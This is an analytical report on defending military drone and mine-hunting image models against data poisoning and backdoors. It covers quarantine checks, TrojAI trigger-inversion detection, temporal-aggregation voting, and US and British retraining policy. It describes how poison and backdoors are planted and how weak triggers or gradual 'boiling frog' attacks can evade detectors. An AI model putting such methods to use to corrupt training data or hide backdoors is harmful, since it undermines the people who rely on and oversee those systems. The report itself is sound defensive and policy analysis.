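Even a filter with good error rates produces many false alarms when poisoned data is rare. Suppose an update of 100,000 frames contains 100 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned frames but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 90 poisoned frames and 4,995 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned frames | 90 | 10 | 100 |
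| Clean frames | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All frames | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged frames are poisoned. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each flagged frame would need about 42 hours to check them all. Tired analysts would probably miss some of the 90 poisoned frames.

SAGE would have the same problem. In one CIFAR-10 test, it flagged all 500 poisoned images and about 347 of the 49,500 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. At that rate, it would flag about 700 clean frames in this update and at most 100 poisoned ones. Its test results look better partly because poison made up 1% of the images, ten times the share in this update.

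Requiring two filters to agree would help if they made independent mistakes. With the same error rates, they would jointly flag 81 poisoned frames and about 250 clean ones. But two filters that both look for unusual frames will often flag the same clean ones.

Discarding everything the filter flags would leave only ten poisoned frames, but it would also remove the 5% of clean data that the developers most need for retraining. A filter of this kind flags frames that differ from what the force already has, such as those showing the first snow, a new camouflage pattern or a vehicle that reached the front last week.

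Poisoned frames and valuable frames are both often unusual, because a frame that closely matches the existing data and has the label the model already expects will hardly change the model. An enemy who wants to change it has to supply something different, but a sensor that has not been tampered with also produces different data when it records new conditions. The Prom study of code-analysis models showed that relabelling a small number of unfamiliar inputs can greatly improve accuracy. A filter that automatically discards such inputs could lose that improvement.

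Suppose 1,000 of the clean frames show a new type of launcher and the filter flags 600 of them. Discarding those 600 would barely change the size of the update but would remove 60% of the clean examples of the new launcher. A force should therefore use the filter to decide which frames people examine first, and delete a frame only when it has another reason to distrust it.

### A quarantine for new field data

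A force can combine these checks by quarantining new data, keeping it out of the training set until it passes them. No single check is reliable enough to use alone, but each catches some poisoned data that the others miss.

| Step | What the force does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Keeps new data where training programs cannot read it | Data that an intruder writes directly into the training set |
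| Source checks | Verifies signatures and looks for sources that supply an unusual share | Genuine footage of staged scenes |
| Comparison with a trusted reference set | Flags frames and labels that do not fit verified examples | Poison designed to look normal |
| Human sampling | Has people inspect flagged scenes and a sample of the rest | Decoys that also fool people |
| Trial training | Trains small models with and without the new batch | Harm to objects missing from the reference set |
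| Tests of the trained model | Tests the full retrained model and searches it for backdoors | Backdoors whose triggers nobody finds |
| Release or rejection | Approves the data and model, rejects them or asks for more evidence | Anything that every earlier step missed |

Analysts can check sources with the provenance records described earlier, which show which unit and sensor supplied each frame. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. The paper recommends ensuring that a small group of users can't supply a large fraction of the training data. A force could apply the same rule to places as well as drones. If a tenth of all new launcher frames show the same tree line, analysts should find out why before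 anyone trains on them.

**The trusted reference set.** The comparison, the trial training and the tests of the trained model all depend on a protected set of verified examples. People should verify each example using evidence other than the picture itself. Suitable examples include captured vehicles, a force's own vehicles filmed on a range, and objects that a second kind of sensor has confirmed. The set should also include known decoys with correct labels.

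The coverage of the clean set matters at least as much as its size. When Han and colleagues chose their clean examples at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE wrongly removed several times as many clean images. A military clean set needs examples of every important vehicle in different seasons, at different distances and from different sensors. It also has to grow, or every frame from the first winter of a war will look suspicious. The people who add to it should not be the ones who label the daily footage, because one compromised annotator could then corrupt both.

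A force should keep some of its trusted examples solely for testing, as DoD's manual requires for its independent test data. Koh and colleagues point out that training only on trusted examples solves the problem if there are enough of them, but they consider it an open question whether a small set can be used to defeat attackers without also rejecting good but unfamiliar data.

Human reviewers are unlikely to find rare poison by checking a small random sample. In the example with 100 poisoned frames in 100,000, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. But drone footage can be divided into scenes. If the update consists of 1,000 scenes with 100 frames each, and all the poisoned frames are from one staged scene, checking one frame from every scene guarantees that a reviewer sees a poisoned frame. At 30 seconds per frame,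 this takes about eight hours. Reviewers may still fail to recognise the decoy, so they should be able to see the surrounding video and any other footage of the place. A tool such as *AutoDetect* can help with digitally added patches, which people may overlook.

**Trial training** applies "reject on negative impact" to batches. The developers train one small model on part of the reference set and another on the same part plus the new batch. They then test both on the rest of the reference set and compare the results separately for each type of vehicle, because an average over all vehicles could hide a large drop in performance on one rare launcher.

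A drop in accuracy should lead to an investigation, because unpoisoned data can also cause a drop. For example, adding snow scenes may make a small model slightly worse on summer images. An enemy may also spread poison over many batches, so that no single batch does enough harm to attract attention. *Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests that a person should verify the model if it diverges greatly from either the original or the previous version. Comparing the model with an older version protects better against gradual poisoning, such as the "boiling frog" attack.

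### Searching a finished model for backdoors

The most thorough research on the next step comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Its researchers call backdoors "trojans". IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

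*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and needs no test images, but it works best on small models and when there are other models to compare with. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

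Trigger inversion also produces a reconstruction of the trigger that a person can inspect. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team used its tool to reconstruct the triggers in a civilian image classifier. People tried to identify each trigger from its reconstruction by choosing from eight answers, so guessing would have been right about 12% of the time. The share who chose correctly was 92% for a clownfish patch, 85% for a fork and only 3% for an apple. An analyst shown a recognisable panel or symbol could search the archive for it, but a blurred reconstruction might be no help.

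False alarms were a persistent problem here too. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and the detectors can mistake these for planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and note that an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted backdoors. The model that learned to recognise decoys by their wooden wheels would have this kind of fault. A force should repair such a model whether or not an enemy intended the fault, so an alarm can be useful even when nobody has poisoned the data.

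Detectors also tended to overfit, learning peculiarities of the models they were trained on. They were very sensitive to changes in training settings, and methods developed for images needed a lot of work before they could handle text. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team.

Weak backdoors, whose triggers work less reliably, were sometimes much harder to detect. Four detectors had perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' performance varied widely and in the worst case was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier test on smaller question-answering models, most detectors did about as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. The result for language models is still a concern, because an enemy facing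 hundreds of drones may be satisfied with a trigger that works half the time.

TrojAI concentrated on models from outside sources, whose training data the user may never see. A force that retrains its own models can go back to the training data when a reconstructed trigger looks suspicious. It can also train clean comparison models on its trusted reference set. These should use the same type of network and training settings as the fielded model, because the detectors are sensitive to such differences.

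Developers may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because repairs may leave part of the backdoor behind. Reese told AFCEA, a military communications association, that training a smaller model to imitate the larger one was "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers. If developers have an earlier clean model, discarding the new one is safer than repairing it.

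### Release or rejection

The NCSC says developers should treat a retrained model as new, because it may behave quite differently from the old one, particularly on inputs the old one handled poorly. It suggests running updated models in a separate test environment before release. Bursztein recommends a "dark launch", in which the old and new classifiers process the same traffic so developers can compare their outputs. A model that fails on a curated "golden dataset" should not go into service.

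On a drone, the current model could keep guiding the operator while the new one processes the same video without affecting the mission. Analysts would then examine the cases where the two models disagree. If the launchers that only the old model finds are all under the same kind of net, the analysts know to inspect the new data that shows such nets. The test will not reveal a backdoor if the enemy keeps the trigger hidden until later.

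The force should keep rejected data in sealed storage, because confirmed poison can provide verified examples for a method like SAGE, and analysts may later find that some of the rejected data was genuine. The NCSC says people will probably need to review filtered data regularly, and may need to update the filters when adversaries find ways around them.

Some scenes will remain uncertain after every check. If analysts cannot decide whether a new launcher is real, they can leave the frames that show it in quarantine while the rest of the batch goes on to training, and return to them when another sensor films the object or troops reach the site.

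## Limiting the influence of recent data

Some poisoned frames will pass every check in a quarantine. A force can still limit the damage by capping how much recent data can change a model's answers. Wang and Feizi designed such a cap in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) and tested it on a civilian classifier, updated monthly, that sorts news headlines by topic.

### Earliness and duration

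Most earlier guarantees against poisoning hold only up to a certain number of poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), whose method Wang and Feizi adapted, splits the training set into k parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one model and change only one vote. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the method guaranteed that its predictions for at least half of the test images would stay the same even if an attacker inserted or deleted more than 500 training images.

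An enemy with decoys could easily exceed that number. A hash would scatter the 1,800 frames from one minute of decoy footage across all the parts. With 24 parts, each would get about 75 frames, and the enemy might corrupt every model.

Wang and Feizi measure an attack in time instead, using the date of each example. Earliness is how long before a model update the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If an army stages decoys from the start of March to the end of May, and the other side updates its model at the end of August, the attack has an earliness of six months and a duration of three.

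Neither figure depends on how many decoys the army builds. The army can stage any number of scenes in May, but if the dates are reliable, it cannot add to April's data once April has ended. A limit based on time can therefore constrain even an attacker who can produce unlimited examples.

### A vote among monthly models

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains one model on the data from each period and lets the latest k models vote. If poisoning began e months before the update, only the e newest monthly models can contain any. The guarantee assumes the worst, which is that all e of them vote for the same wrong answer. The result still cannot change if

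(votes for the current answer among the k − e oldest models) − (votes for the strongest rival among those models) ≥ e

This assumes that ties favour the current answer. Otherwise the lead has to be greater than e.

For example, suppose 24 monthly models classify a picture of a vehicle. Of the 16 oldest, 12 answer "launcher" and four answer "truck". The enemy began poisoning the data eight months ago and has made all eight of the newest models answer "truck". The vote is tied 12 to 12, so the tie rule keeps the answer at "launcher". A ninth month of poisoning could change the result. If the model from that month was one of the 12 that answered "launcher", "truck" would win by 13 votes to 11.

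Even if all 24 models answered "launcher" before the attack, 12 months of poisoning could produce a tie, and 13 months could change the answer. To protect against an attack that began e months ago, a force therefore needs at least 2e monthly models.

The software can calculate the guarantee for each picture from the votes alone, without knowing whether anyone has attacked. The guarantee also works against backdoors if enough of the older models still answer "launcher" when the trigger is in view. They probably will, because models trained before the attack never learned to respond to the trigger. But the guarantee covers only the stability of an answer, so if 20 of the 24 models mistake a launcher for a truck, it applies to that wrong answer too.

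### Why longer training windows weaken protection

If one month doesn't provide enough examples to train a good model, developers can train each model on several months of data, in overlapping windows. This doesn't affect the earliness guarantee. With 12-month windows, poison that began eight months ago can still reach only the eight newest models, because the older models' windows closed before the attack started.

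Protection against short attacks weakens, because one month of poisoned data now falls within the windows of 12 different models. In general, if each window covers n months, an attack lasting d months can affect d + n − 1 models.

| Duration of the attack | Models reached with 1-month windows | With 3-month windows | With 12-month windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 months | 3 | 5 | 14 |
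| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 17 |

A unanimous vote of 24 models can lose up to 12 of them without a change in the result. It would therefore survive a six-month attack if each model used one or three months of data, but only a one-month attack if each used 12 months.

### What older data costs

Wang and Feizi used 191,939 headlines published over 71 months to simulate a service that keeps collecting headlines and regularly releases an updated model. For a sizeable share of the test headlines, temporal aggregation guaranteed that attacks begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier could not change the result.

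They also measured how relying on older data affects accuracy. Training on 12 months of headlines instead of one month reduced overall accuracy only slightly, from 54.09% to 53.15%. But accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while accuracy on travel improved.

Travel headlines probably change little from year to year, so the extra months simply provided more examples. World news changes with events, and editors may also change which stories they file under that heading. In a war, the classes that change fastest are likely to include the enemy's newest equipment, so a force should measure how much accuracy it loses for each type of vehicle when it limits the influence of recent data.

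The guarantee also slows learning from clean data, because an answer that withstands eight months of poisoned data also withstands eight months of clean data. Suppose a new launcher reached the front three months ago. At most three of the 24 models have trained on pictures of it, and the rest will label it as whatever it most resembles. If most of them choose "truck", drones could keep misidentifying the launcher for about a year.

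A force could avoid much of this delay by using the vote only to warn the operator. The newest model would guide the drone while the older ones voted on the same images, and the operator would see both answers whenever the two differed. This gives up the guarantee, since a tired operator may accept the wrong answer. But the newest model could recognise the new launcher straight away, and analysts would know which recent frames to inspect first.

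### Holding new data back

A simpler way to limit the influence of recent data is to keep all of it out of training for a fixed time. This gives analysts a chance to find poisoned data before it reaches a model, but any they miss will still have its full effect once it is used in training.

According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a holding period for new data works only if it is longer than the time needed to detect tampering. The study examined Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. They usually download copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and an attacker can predict roughly when the copying program will reach each article. A malicious edit made just beforehand gets into the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. By a conservative estimate, attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way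 if nothing else had stopped them.

The study proposes that Wikipedia hold each copy for a while and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. On the English site, extending the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The longer wait would help less with rarely visited articles, and an edit that looks valid to a human reader could still get through.

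Software developers have recently adopted the same idea. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the outside code a program uses, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone published malicious versions of several very popular JavaScript packages, and the community caught them in about two hours. William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight gave attackers less than a week to reach users, as cited in *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

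Battlefield footage is harder to check than a popular software release. Thousands of people and automatic scanners examine the release, and malicious code usually does something they can recognise. Few people see the frames in a closed military archive, and a convincing plywood launcher may fool all of them until troops reach the site. GitHub also warns that its delay does little against backdoors that lie dormant.

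A force could set its holding period by checking how long its analysts took to expose past decoys. If they exposed nine out of ten within six weeks, six weeks would be a reasonable start. The share of all decoys exposed in that time would be lower, however, because the records leave out those that nobody has exposed.

Dependabot exempts security updates from its waiting period and proposes them immediately. A force would want a similar exception for footage of a new weapon. But an enemy who expected this could stage a new weapon to get footage of it into training quickly. Frames that skip the wait should therefore need stronger evidence, such as detection of the same object by a second type of sensor.

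A holding period and a vote can be used together. A delay of a few weeks gives analysts time to find and remove poisoned data, and the vote limits the effect of any they miss.

### Keeping the months separate

Temporal aggregation depends on each frame being assigned to the right month. An enemy who can backdate frames could poison all 24 models at once. A captured drone's clock is unreliable, so the force should sort frames by when they reached the archive. It should also freeze each monthly model after training it. If a frame arrives in June with a January date, the developers can use it in June's model or leave it out, but it cannot affect January's.

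The models also have to be independent of one another. Developers often save time by training last month's model further, but then poison in February's data can carry over into March's model. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn a series of tasks this way without keeping old examples. The attacker could alter only one task's data and had no access to the model or the other tasks' data. Ordinary image corruptions in that one task made the model worse both at remembering earlier tasks and at learning new ones.

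Later training on clean data may not repair a poisoned model. In the BadDet experiments on civilian photographs, a backdoor in an object detector survived further training on a clean dataset. Each monthly model should therefore start from the same trusted parameters, not from the previous month's model. In temporal aggregation, a poisoned model eventually leaves the vote, after 24 months in the example, even if no one has discovered the fault.

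Poison can also spread between months through pseudo-labels. If February's model labels March's frames, poison from February can influence March's model even though that model is not trained on any February frames. People could label the frames instead, or a fixed model trained before all 24 months could, though it would not recognise new equipment.

### Enough data for every model

Splitting a dataset among several models leaves each with less training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) tested this on civilian data about linked items. When the data was split into 100 parts, accuracy on clean data dropped to just over 20%. On smaller datasets where an attacker could alter both labels and links, the researchers could usually split the data into only about ten parts, which was too few to provide a useful guarantee against even one poisoned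 label or link.

Military images are often scarce. In a TNO study, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) collected 959 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle from the web. They trained detectors on either eight or 24 real pictures of each type, perhaps as many as a force would get of a rare launcher in a month. They then used the same pictures to adapt an image generator and added its output to the detectors' training data. With eight real pictures per type, this raised the detection score by up to 8.0 percentage points.

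A force could add generated images to a month that has little data, but it would need to adapt a separate generator for each month. If all 24 models were trained on images from one generator, a few staged pictures in that generator's training data could influence every model's vote.

Ukraine's archive of 5 million annotated frames is much larger. Spread evenly over 24 months, it would provide about 208,000 frames a month, which should be plenty for common vehicles. But of the 24 models voting in early January, only six would have trained on frames from December, January or February. The other 18 would have trained on much less snow imagery and could outvote them on a snow-covered tank. Training every model on a full year of data would solve this, but 12-month windows would provide weak protection against short attacks.

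Computer-generated images of bad weather may be a better solution. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) studied detectors that spot drones from the ground and found that existing collections of real pictures contain hardly any visible rain, snow or fog. They used a game engine to create 55,187 images of the same city scenes in different seasons and weather. Adding these images to more general computer-generated training data reduced both missed drones and false alarms on real pictures. A force could include generated snow scenes in the training data for every monthly model, and an enemy could not influence those scenes by staging anything in front of a camera.

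### Enemies who poison for years

With 24 monthly models, temporal aggregation gives no guarantee against an attack that began more than 12 months before the update. The full-scale war in Ukraine has lasted nearly five years. Protection against poisoning that began five years ago would require at least 120 monthly models, the oldest trained on footage from ten years ago. An enemy can also poison the data slowly, as in the "boiling frog" attack, so that no single month looks unusual.

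Some defences other than voting also struggle against long campaigns. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed a single model that learns from successive batches of data, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous parameters. They asked when the model's error is certain to approach the lowest possible level despite an attacker who knows the model and the data.

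| Batches the attacker poisons | Size of the changes | Do they push the data in a consistent direction? | Can a defence guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share, for as long as training continues | Limited | Yes | No |
| A fixed share, for as long as training continues | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| Only a few in total | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes |
| A fixed share, for as long as training continues | Limited | No | Yes |

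An army that stages the same kind of decoy every month belongs in the top row. A guarantee is impossible there because the defender cannot tell the attack from a real change in conditions. The proof shows only that in some situations no defence of this type is certain to work, so such an attack may still fail.

When the attacker poisons only a few batches, a large change in the model may come from a poisoned batch or from an honest batch that is correcting earlier damage, and the defender has to avoid confusing the two. Hu and Duan's method compares the last two updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them. It can then detect an attack in either batch and reject that batch.

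A force that expects years of poisoning could reserve some votes for models trained only on footage it has taken of captured vehicles. If 12 of the 24 votes belonged to such models and ties were resolved in their favour, no amount of field data, poisoned or not, could overturn an answer on which all 12 agreed. This method therefore suits old, familiar vehicles better than new ones.

A long campaign also gives an enemy time to watch the model and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that Wang and Feizi's attacker does not do this. The guarantee for any single answer still holds against an adaptive enemy, because it holds whatever the poisoned months contain. But such an enemy could notice which vehicles the drones identify inconsistently and concentrate on those, since a divided vote gives little or no guarantee. Bose and colleagues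 calculated limits on the damage an adaptive attacker can do, but only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers.

### Later guarantees and object detectors

The usual guarantee for a vote among models pessimistically assumes that a single poisoned example compromises a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can tolerate, using knowledge of that model. With this information, as few as ten models can provide stronger guarantees than 1,000 models without it. The method covers only false labels, so it would help against a dishonest annotator but not against altered or added images.

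Votes also seem to work better in practice than the worst case suggests. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack meant to make a small language model insert a chosen name or topic into its answers. The attacker altered 10% of the examples that teach the model which answers people prefer. In the most successful case, the attack worked 47.0% of the time on a single model but only 1.86% of the time on a vote among 20 models.

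*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a guarantee for a single model trained in the usual way, which avoids the need to train many models. But the guarantee depends on a limit on how many examples the attacker can alter, and an enemy that can stage thousands of frames may exceed it.

No one appears to have published a voting-based guarantee for object detectors, which most drones need. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested voting on a larger image collection than earlier studies had used, but its models still gave one label to a whole image. Chiang and colleagues produced a guarantee for detectors in *Detection as Regression*, but it covers only small changes to the input of a trained model, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

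Detectors are harder to combine because they must find objects as well as name them. One model may draw a box around a launcher, another around both the launcher and the truck next to it, and a third may draw nothing. The software has to decide which boxes refer to the same object before it can count votes. It also has to count a missing box as a vote for "nothing there", or the models that still detect launchers won't outvote an attacker who hides them.

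A force could build such a system by collecting the boxes from all 24 detectors and checking each one with every detector. That would take roughly 24 times as much computing as running one detector, which is too much for most small drones. A ground station could do it for recorded footage, where a delay of a few minutes matters less.

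## Fast retraining against data checks in US and British programmes

Holding periods and votes slow a model's learning, while many military programmes are trying to speed it up. The best-documented of these programmes is Project AMMO, in which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the US Navy update the models that underwater drones use to find mines.

### Project AMMO

A mine-hunting drone scans the seabed with cameras and side-scan sonar, which builds a picture from sound echoes, and a model marks the objects that look like mines. Conditions vary widely from place to place. In coastal waters, marine life clutters the picture, according to the Navy SBIR research notice *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*. Alex Campbell, DIU's Navy lead, told Latent AI, one of the companies involved, that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed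 off Hawaii, and that models must also cope with "constantly changing adversary tactics".

DIU advertised for retraining tools in May 2022, according to Fiddler AI, another of the companies. DIU signed prototype agreements with five firms that autumn and cleared their tools for production in June 2024, ExecutiveBiz reported. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes an award that extended the work beyond mines. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*, the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal in 2026 with the lead company, Domino Data Lab, for work in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined.

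Each company handles part of the retraining loop. Domino's platform takes in the sonar and camera images, tracks how the models perform at sea, flags failures and sends fixes to the drones, according to Particle.news' *Navy Awards Up to $99.7 Million AI Deal to Speed Mine-Hunting*. Domino Data Lab's *How the US Navy Is Improving Underwater Mine Detection with MLOps* calls the platform a "factory" that also connects Weights & Biases tools for recording training runs and Fiddler AI tools for monitoring finished models. Latent AI's software shrinks each model to fit the drone's small computer.

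### How much faster the updates became

Everyone involved reports a large cut in update time, but the figures differ.

| Source | What got faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and Domino Data Lab | Updating a model | Six months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, on the 2025 award | Updating a model | Six months | A few days, "a 97% decrease" |
| Latent AI | Updating a model | No figure | 18 times faster |
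| Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| The same Domino article | Deployment to drones | 6 months | 6 days |

A 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days, while an 18-fold cut leaves about ten. Domino does not say whether its two six-day periods overlap. If they don't, a complete update takes 12 days. Latent AI says the old process took "up to" six months, so a typical update may have been quicker and the improvement smaller.

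All these figures come from DIU or from companies selling the tools. A cut from months to between five and 12 days is still believable, because much of the old delay probably came from moving models by hand between incompatible systems, a job software can do in hours. None of the figures measures how many more mines the drones find.

The vendors emphasise monitoring and governance in their accounts, and a Navy commander quoted by Latent AI was "confident in their performance". Monitoring would reveal a model that suddenly missed many mines, but not that somebody had arranged objects on the seabed for the drones to record. Both the Navy and Ukraine may check their recordings for staged scenes without publishing how they do it.

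Mine-hunters usually send a diver or a camera to inspect a suspicious object before dealing with it, which gives much better labels than drone crews on land get from a distant view of a launcher. But a six-day cycle leaves little time for inspections, so developers must either leave out recent objects or accept unconfirmed labels. Even correct labels can help an enemy, as with the launchers' wooden wheels. Once inspectors had labelled hundreds of harmless steel drums "not a mine", the enemy could put real mines inside the same kind of drum.

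Lockheed Martin (2026) says that operators on the ground during the RIMPAC 2026 naval exercise retrained the models of SensorMAX, its submarine-hunting system, on new sounds "in minutes". Nobody can investigate a sound's origin that quickly, and an enemy submarine could easily release a decoy that plays recordings.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, made speed official policy in a January strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants feedback from field experiments "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt.

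The memorandum's best-known deadline applies only to general-purpose models from commercial vendors. Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange for the latest of these models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The deadline therefore does not cover a mine detector that the Navy retrains itself.

Two other orders matter more for poisoning. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also gives the department's AI office broad powers to release data to developers, and anyone who refuses a request must justify the refusal within seven days. Wider release will help developers who need field recordings, but a bad batch can also reach more projects before anyone has examined it.

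The memorandum treats two decades of "combat-proven operational data" as an American advantage. It does not mention data poisoning or set any rule for the data used in retraining.

### US rules on retesting and security

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it apparently does not apply to a drone that only looks for mines, though it might apply to one that also carries a charge to destroy them, even though a ship that relies on a false "all clear" from either drone is in equal danger.

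For the weapons it covers, *DoDD 3000.09* requires "appropriate" testing of changes made after the first operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must also confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so updates must be fast as well as careful. The directive mentions spoofing and decoys as causes of failure and requires monitoring for changes in "data inputs" once a weapon is in service, but it does not mention poisoning or set rules for retraining data.

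A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets "substantially differ" from those already approved. It is unclear how this rule applies to retraining, which changes a model's parameters but not its program. Fifty small updates could each fall short of a substantial difference but together produce a very different weapon, much as the "boiling frog" attack moved a detector a little each week.

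*DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, an opinion piece published by AFCEA, argues that the directive holds back systems that learn by requiring extensive testing after any software change. The criticism has some merit, but the 2023 text is more flexible than the piece suggests, because it calls for automated testing wherever feasible and many automated tests take only hours.

The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum dates from June 5, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), so the update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that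 Senator Ruben Gallego had asked what the department was doing to prevent unintended harm from a "compressed" rewrite.

The presidential order does more about data than the January strategy. It defines AI security to include "data pipelines and labeling systems", and it called for baseline security practices and standard test methods by early October. It also requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Nobody can guarantee this outcome for a model trained on pictures of the enemy, so the detailed practices will be the useful part.

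The DoD manual on operational testing, issued in December 2024, comes closest to dealing with poisoned updates. It requires the independent test data described earlier, as well as test plans that explain when, how and how often developers train each model, and which tests follow. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning. Testers must also support monitoring that can detect drift and return a system to an earlier version. The manual does not apply to generative AI. Because it is department policy but implements testing duties set by law, it is uncertain how much of it the Barrier Removal Board could waive.

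| US document | What it contains on retraining | Does it name data poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy memorandum, January 2026 | Faster updates, no rule on the data | No |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Security for data pipelines and labelling | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Appropriate tests after changes, and rapid reprogramming on new data | No |
| DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024 | How often developers train, and what tests follow | Yes |
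| Defence act for 2026, sections 1512 and 1513 | A security framework that covers the data used to develop a system | Yes, in section 1513 |

In the same defence act, the United States Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notifying Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. This gives some outside oversight, but a retrained model that never needed a senior review would not need a waiver of that review either.

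Rules that require retesting are also hard to apply when models change quickly. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. If a thorough test took a month, the model on AMMO's drones would have been replaced several times before the test ended.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main policy is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its cover note calls on defence to embrace AI "at pace" and to assure staff, Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely.

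The British approach relies on reviewing a system throughout its life. Section 6 of JSP 936 covers AI lifecycles, according to *Principles into Practice*, an online guide to military AI ethics. The guide's own lifecycle outline allows for models that keep learning in use, and calls for regular monitoring and malfunction reports. The law firm Burges Salmon describes related advice for industry, which treats assurance as a repeated cycle and recommends "data cards" describing the data behind a model. If developers retrain a model every six days, its data card will be out of date within a week unless software updates it.

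*Supporting Resources* notes that Part 2 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the general public. Companies outside defence therefore can't see all the questions that British project teams have to answer. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) does mention data poisoning by name, but it is voluntary and not specific to defence.

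Britain will soon need a clear answer on retraining data, because British firms are about to train models on Ukrainian frames they cannot inspect.

### What three weeks of waiting costs

The argument for fast retraining is that an outdated model fails now, against an enemy who may adapt every week, while nobody has confirmed a case of a poisoned military retraining set. A simple calculation with invented numbers supports this argument.

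Suppose a model loses half a percentage point of accuracy for every week that its training data ages. Holding each new batch for three weeks then costs

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points

Suppose also that 2% of batches are poisoned, that a poisoned batch lowers the next model's accuracy by 40 points, and that checks during the three weeks catch half of the poisoned batches. Waiting then saves, on average,

0.02 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.4 points

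On these numbers, the force should release the update immediately, because waiting leaves it 1.1 points worse off. A three-week wait would be worthwhile only if the share of poisoned batches reached 7.5%.

Faster checks change the answer. A wait of 0.8 weeks, or about five and a half days, loses only 0.4 points, so checks that caught half the poison in that time would make up for the loss. Verifying signatures and training small trial models should take hours or days. Waiting for troops to reach a suspected decoy may take months, and a force can't hold every batch for that long.

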